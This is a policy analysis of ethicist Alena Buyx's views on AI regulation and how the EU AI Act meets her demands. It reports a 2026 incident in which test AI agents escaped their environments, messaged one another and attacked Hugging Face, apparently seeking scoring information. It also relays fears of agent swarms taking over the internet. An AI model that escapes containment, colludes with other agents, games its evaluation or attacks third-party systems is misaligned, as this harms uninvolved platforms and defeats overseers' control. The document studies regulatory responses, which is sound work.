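Buyx's best argument for regulation was the example of a program that detected tuberculosis. It was right in 70 percent of cases, compared with 50 percent for people. But it had used only the edges of the images, which showed whether they came from a stationary or a mobile machine. That could predict illness if, for example, hospitals used mobile machines mainly for their sickest patients. The program would then fail in a clinic with only one kind of machine. Buyx concluded that AI cannot be "a complete black box" and that its training data must represent all genders and social groups. A regulator could also, for example, require a test on images from other hospitals.

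PresseBox does not report her mentioning the AI Act by name, but several of her points concerned matters it covers. She asked for transparency and mandatory labelling. The Act's transparency duties cover part of this, although they would not apply until August 2026. She was also glad that the EU bans the use of facial recognition to monitor pupils' attention, but the Act's ban on inferring emotions in schools did not yet apply when she spoke. It took effect in February 2025. Her dismissal of bans probably referred to bans on AI as such, since she approved of this ban on a particular use.

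Buyx wanted common minimum standards for the whole world. When the German, French and British ethics councils held discussions in London in September 2023, their members wanted democratic countries to set minimum standards together. Her goal was more ambitious because it would also need the agreement of countries such as China. She thought Europe could demand standards only if it kept up technologically, because keeping up would create a balance of power.

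That is partly right. The AI Act relies on access to the European market, so an American company that wants to sell there has to comply, even if it has no European rival. But if the company decides to stay away, Europe is much better off with its own models. Germany, France and Italy had also argued from the need for European technology when they opposed binding duties. Buyx used that need to argue for standards, but she did not say in the lecture whether developers of general-purpose models should have binding duties.

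### Doctors, nurses and data protection

In October 2024, Buyx mostly addressed the people who would use AI. She told the doctors in Bonn that its potential was "der Hammer" (roughly, "amazing"), but that they must never hand over overall responsibility for diagnosis and treatment. She urged them to take part in developing medical AI, because otherwise companies would sell them products designed without their input. This is sensible advice that doesn't need a new law, although hospitals would have to give doctors time to take part.

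Her criticism in Bonn concerned data protection rules. According to Gerst, she and the other speaker, a hospital executive, agreed that Germans were "notoriously sceptical" about sharing data. They said that medical AI needs large amounts of anonymised health data for training, and that data protection often makes the data unnecessarily hard to provide. Buyx had discussed the same conflict in May with Ulrich Kelber, then the federal data protection commissioner, at the re:publica conference in Berlin. MCML's short notice *Alena Buyx at Re:publica 2024* (2024) gives the subject but not her arguments.

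Later that month, Gebhart (2024) interviewed her at ConSozial, a trade fair for social services in Nuremberg. According to NürnbergMesse's *Medical ethicist Alena Buyx*, she wanted AI to take over tiring and repetitive administrative work from carers but to stay out of the core of nursing, where the relationship between patient and carer should remain human. The AI Act does not make this distinction. A care home could use a talking machine to keep a lonely resident company without breaking the Act's transparency rules, as long as the resident knew it was a machine.

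## 2025 to 2026: Buyx on AI agents, company responsibility and regulators' access

Buyx's next known statement on the companies that develop AI came almost two years after the Nuremberg trade fair in October 2024. Her known appearances in between dealt with other questions. MCML (2025) announced that she was in an ARD television documentary about digital copies of the dead and AI partners. In March 2026, she discussed whether AI should make life-and-death decisions in the newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, according to MCML's *Alena Buyx Featured in Süddeutsche Zeitung* (2026). The same notice mentions a warning about American technolibertarianism from Nida-Rümelin, not Buyx.

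Buyx's closest work to this subject from 2025 is an academic article on medicine, *Publication on Responsibility in Healthcare AI*. Willem, Buyx and Müller (2025) begin it with the question of who is responsible when machine learning influences a diagnosis and something goes wrong. They examine how researchers think about responsibility as their work moves from the lab into practice. The article takes up the problem of how to divide responsibility among many people, which the Ethics Council had only partly solved in 2023. In the summer of 2026, however, AI agents caused trouble outside the lab while their developer was still testing them.

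### The July break-in and the September warnings

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the cybersecurity skills of AI agents when some of them broke into Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that should have had no contact with one another had exchanged messages, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be looking mainly for information about how the test was scored.

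On the weekend of 12–13 September, Dario Amodei, head of OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, called for slower AI development, citing the attack as one reason. He feared that within six to twelve months a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk expressed support within hours.

*Verlangsamte KI-Forschung nötig?* (Hagendorff, Hennig and colleagues, 2026) is a collection of expert comments from Science Media Center Germany on three proposals in Amodei's post. First, he wanted outside teams to have largely unrestricted access to the places where the leading American companies develop, test and monitor their models. Second, he wanted democratic states to agree on common rules, voluntary at first and later legally binding. For example, a model capable of breaking out of a test environment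 would need a certificate that it was very unlikely to do so. Third, he wanted countries to coordinate the pace of development worldwide, with a possible halt if dangers appeared.

The companies' motives immediately drew suspicion. Lagozinski (2026), in *Debatte über künstliche Intelligenz*, reported that experts did not think the companies were acting out of altruism. Science Media Center Germany pointed out that warnings can advertise a product's power and protect a company against blame for later incidents. But a warning can be correct even if the company has selfish reasons for giving it, and the attack on Hugging Face is better evidence of danger than chief executives' writing about it.

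### What Buyx told the Funke newspapers

Buyx gave her view to newspapers of the Funke media group, and the news agency dts carried it on 16 September. Unternehmen-Heute published the agency's report as *Buyx warnt vor unkontrollierbaren KI-Risiken*. The report is almost entirely in indirect speech, and its only direct quotation is "großer Sorge" (great concern), so the wording of the rest may not be hers.

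According to the agency, she said that scientists had been warning of uncontrollable risks for many years and were not being hysterical, and that it was very serious when even the developers warned of the gravest harm. She was greatly concerned about how irresponsibly some large technology companies were behaving in the global race, and she doubted that the big AI companies could live up to their responsibility on their own.

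That doubt is her clearest known answer on whether developers can regulate themselves. She had called for red lines in 2023, but as the Institute for the History and Ethics of Medicine summarised them, these could still have been voluntary pledges. By 2026 she was also plainly more worried than in 2024, when she called the debate about AI "very hysterical" in Heilbronn. The two remarks are compatible, since in 2024 she was talking about the public debate and later about warnings from scientists.

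The agency gives no reason for her doubt, but competition would be a good one. Suppose two companies are about to release similar models, and one discovers that its agents sometimes leave the test environment, a problem that takes three months to fix. If it waits, it may lose customers to its competitor, and if the competitor releases anyway, waiting doesn't make the world much safer. Both companies might prefer that both wait, but neither can ensure this alone. A rule that binds both would help more than an appeal to their consciences.

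Buyx took particularly seriously the reports of agents leaving their safety environments, coordinating and attacking platforms. She said this could in future affect hospitals, energy suppliers or waterworks, and that nobody should dismiss it as an abstract scenario. The Hugging Face attack supports her concern about attacks on platforms, but it does not establish that agents could shut down a waterworks, which uses different equipment and may keep its controls off the internet. An attack on a hospital is easier to believe. In 2020, human criminals crippled the computers of Düsseldorf's university hospital, apparently by mistake, and it could not take emergency patients for nearly two weeks.

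The Ethics Council's view that machines cannot act does not lessen the harm to a hospital whose computers stop working, but it does affect who should be held responsible. Buyx addressed the companies rather than their agents, which fits the Council's idea of human authorship. The view also helps explain why existing criminal law may not be enough. German hacking offences require intent, which a prosecutor would struggle to prove if no person had chosen the target. Duties that a developer must fulfil beforehand avoid this difficulty.

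### Her three demands and the AI Act

Buyx demanded that companies get their systems and the associated risks reliably under control before any further race, that they disclose what they are developing, and that regulators have effective "Zugriff" on the technology. The German word means access, but also the ability to take hold of something and intervene. The agency's report doesn't mention the AI Act, although the Commission's powers to enforce its rules on general-purpose models had begun only six weeks earlier. These are the articles that come closest to what she wanted:

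| Demand | Article | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 55 | Providers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and secure the models |
| Disclosure | 52 | A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model meets, or will meet, the criterion for systemic risk |
| Disclosure | 53 | Providers must keep technical documentation for the AI Office and publish a summary of the training content |
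| Access | 91 | The Commission may demand documents and information |
| Access | 92 | The Commission may evaluate a model, if necessary with access to its source code, and may appoint independent experts to do so |
| Access | 93 | The Commission may require a provider to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
| Access | 101 | The Commission may fine providers, including those that withhold information or refuse access |

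Her demand for control goes well beyond Article 55, under which providers need no permission before they release a model, and a poor assessment is discovered only if somebody checks it. The safety chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is stricter, because its signatories commit to continue developing or offering a model only if they find its systemic risks acceptable. This is quite close to what Buyx asked for, except that each company sets and applies its own criteria for acceptable risk.

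How far she would go depends on what "reliably under control" means. It could mean that companies must keep agents inside their test environments before they run larger tests, which engineers can work on now and an inspector could check. It could also mean that a company must be able to show that its model will behave well in every situation. Nobody knows how to do this, so the demand would amount to an indefinite halt. The agency does not report her calling for a pause or a moratorium, or saying who should decide when the condition has been met. By her own account, companies cannot be trusted to decide that alone.

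Article 55 also requires incident reporting, but with a gap that matters for attacks like the one in July. The Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as death, serious damage to property or an irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. A break-in that is discovered quickly and does little damage may not qualify, although regulators need that kind of early warning. The Code of Practice partly fills this gap by including serious cybersecurity breaches, which signatories must report within five days.

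Under the AI Act, the AI Office can already learn a good deal about a model, sometimes while it is still in training. The public learns much less, because officials must keep the technical documentation confidential. A summary of the training content and a list of the models with systemic risk must be published, though the list has to respect trade secrets.

The Act grants much of what Buyx wanted if she meant disclosure to regulators, at least for models on the market, but very little if she meant disclosure to everyone. There is a case against full public disclosure, because publishing exactly how a group of agents got out of a test environment could help future attackers. A sensible compromise would be to give regulators and independent testers the details and the public a plain account of what went wrong. In 2023, the Ethics Council wanted something similar for researchers studying social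 media platforms.

Regulatory access is the demand that the Act comes closest to meeting. The power to take a model off the European market is probably a stronger threat than the fines. For a large developer, the maximum fine is 3 percent of annual turnover, or about eleven days' sales, and a company that believes it is a few months from a decisive lead might be willing to pay that.

Regulators also need qualified staff to use their legal powers. Thilo Hagendorff, who leads a research group on AI safety at the University of Stuttgart, said in the collection by Hagendorff and colleagues that Germany does not have a single professorship in AI safety in the narrower sense and trains almost nobody who could test models independently. Germany also missed the deadline of 2 August 2025 for naming its supervisory authorities because its governing coalition had collapsed, according to Science Media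 Center Germany's *KI-Regulierung und deutsche Umsetzung des AI Act*. That delay matters less for the models Buyx discussed, since the Commission supervises them, but the Commission has to recruit from the same small pool of experts.

### Models still in testing

Buyx wanted companies to disclose what they are developing as well as what they sell. Of her proposals, this goes furthest beyond the AI Act, whose Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market or enters service. In October 2026, The Next Web reported that some lawyers believe this exemption covers tests like OpenAI's.

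There are decent arguments against them. The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", and Hugging Face is part of the real world. However, the Act defines such testing as the trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to gather data. An agent that escapes from a laboratory test doesn't obviously fit that description. The wording therefore permits a result that would be strange, in which the Act covers a carefully planned field trial but not an accidental one.

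A better argument for the regulator rests on Article 55, which requires providers to assess risks that may arise from a model's development. In its 2025 guidelines, the Commission counts a model's life from the start of its main training run. Together with the early notification under Article 52, this suggests that lawmakers meant to cover some of what happens before release. A company could answer that these duties apply to a model's development only if it later releases the model. That answer is much weaker if the agents in a test use a model already on sale in Europe, because the Act already applies to that model.

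If nobody outside the company can use a model, the law's wording probably supports the lawyers' reading, while its purpose supports the Commission's. Only the EU's courts can settle this. Until they do, a company might test an unreleased model for months, accidentally let it attack someone else's computers, and then dispute that it had to report to the AI Office. Buyx's demands would close that gap, but lawmakers would still have to decide how early the duties should begin, because a student experimenting with a small model shouldn't have to notify the Commission.

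The Commission has not accepted that it must stay out. By mid-October, it had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, largely the questions a regulator would ask if it wanted the access Buyx called for. On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. Both had disclosed that their agents had got out of test environments and hacked other systems. These are only plans, and an investigation could still end without a fine or even a decision on the exemption.

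### Who wanted to slow down

Buyx made her statement during a dispute over the pace of AI development. Around the same time, the German government opposed slowing it in Europe, while Konstantin von Notz, a Green member of the Bundestag, called for a moratorium on new AI applications. Unternehmen-Heute reported on the day of Buyx's statement that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, had rejected a slowdown.

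Buyx's position is between von Notz's and the government's. She set a condition for continuing, whereas a moratorium requires stopping first. If von Notz meant "applications" literally, his proposal would also affect products unrelated to agents attacking platforms, such as a new program for reading X-rays. Buyx, who has long wanted good medical AI to reach patients, aimed her condition at the companies in the race. It might therefore be compatible with the government's wish not to slow Europe down, since the companies furthest ahead are mostly American. But a European developer that caught up with them would have to meet the same condition, which would then conflict with the government's wish.

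Zuckerberg's refusal supports Buyx's doubt about the companies. A voluntary slowdown needs all the leading developers to take part, and one had declined within days. Meta had also declined to sign the Code of Practice in 2025. Amodei's plan has a similar weakness, because he made it conditional on the United States extending its lead over China. Hagendorff thought the direction was right but that a national arms race was hard to reconcile with a coordinated slowdown. China would have little reason to join an agreement whose purpose included keeping it behind.

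Others wanted outside inspection more than a slower pace. Daniela Gerd tom Markotten, the new managing director of the Hasso Plattner Institute, a computing research institute in Potsdam, proposed a testing authority for the American technology companies, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Managerin an Techbosse* (2026). Her proposal resembles Buyx's demand for access and the first of Amodei's proposals. The important difference is whether a company can send the inspectors away, which Amodei's plan would allow, at least until laws followed.

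Silja Vöneky, a professor of law at the University of Freiburg, offered the most detailed alternative. In Universität Freiburg's *„Kein Hochrisiko-Bereich ist so wenig geregelt wie KI“* (2026), she called it negligent and wrong to leave these problems to the companies. She considers the AI Act's aims right but its rules much too complicated. She also says it cannot contain the dangers of the most capable models and agents, because some of these fall outside its rules and the rules that do apply are too weak. Unlike the law on medicines, the Act has no real approval procedure.

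Buyx would prefer an international treaty under which an independent commission of experts would weigh the risks and benefits of the most capable models before they reach the market. Companies would also have to deposit money to cover damage in the following five years, an idea she published with Thorsten Schmidt in 2022. If a company deposits €1 billion and its model causes no damage, it gets everything back, losing only what the money could have earned elsewhere. If the model causes €300 million in damage, the victims receive that amount and the company gets €700 million back. A company that expects its model to cause damage therefore has a reason to fix it before release.

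The deposit would work well for moderate damage, but it could not cover the hundreds of billions of dollars that Amodei feared unless it were so large that hardly anyone could pay it. It also has the same weakness as the AI Act. Both the deposit and the commission's review are tied to a model's release, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were still in a test. Buyx's brief demand that companies disclose what they are developing would apply earlier than Vöneky's much more careful scheme.

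Vöneky answered the usual objection to a treaty, that the great powers will not sign one, by pointing to the treaties states concluded on nuclear energy and outer space during the Cold War and, more recently, on genetic resources in the high seas. These are fair examples of rivals reaching agreement, but it is easier to count reactors than to find out what a company is training in its data centre. Without some means of checking, each side would suspect the other of cheating. In 2024 Buyx wanted worldwide minimum standards, but the agency's report of her September statement does not mention a treaty.

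### On "Markus Lanz"

On 20 October 2026, Buyx was a guest on the ZDF talk show "Markus Lanz". ZDF's *Markus Lanz vom 20. Oktober 2026* (2026) gives the subject as AI agents that can carry out cyberattacks on their own, along with uses for robots. The other guests were the AI researcher Hans Uszkoreit, the writer Sascha Lobo and Christoph Schell, who runs the robot manufacturer KUKA.

Ewald (2026) recounts in *Bei „Markus Lanz“ wird klar, warum die KI-Giganten gerade nach Vater Staat* that Schell complained early on that Germans talk much less about progress than about how to regulate. This may be partly true of German talk shows, but it is a weak objection to Buyx's September demands, because they concern a handful of companies building the most capable models, and a robot manufacturer that buys a model from one of these companies would benefit from knowing that somebody had tested it.

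No remark from the programme can be attributed to Buyx with certainty. The headline of Express' *Als Expertin über „relativ katastrophale Untergangsszenarien“ durch die KI spricht* (2026) describes an unnamed female expert talking about "relatively catastrophic doomsday scenarios" before Lanz interrupts her. Buyx was the only woman among the four guests, so the phrase is probably hers. But she could have been describing other people's scenarios, and the phrase doesn't show that she thought any of them likely.

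Lobo was angry at Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates, who had told the American broadcaster NBC that AI could trigger events that kill up to a billion people. Lobo said he had struggled to suppress his gag reflex. It is reasonable to be suspicious of such numbers. Hagendorff had made a similar point in September, when he called the claim of a ten percent chance that AI wipes out humanity false precision, because no method leads to that figure. He considered a sudden takeover by AI unlikely but expected a chain of small incidents in which people give up a little more control each time. Buyx's warning in September was closer to this. She spoke of hospitals, energy suppliers and waterworks, and the agency's report contains no estimate from her of how many people might die.
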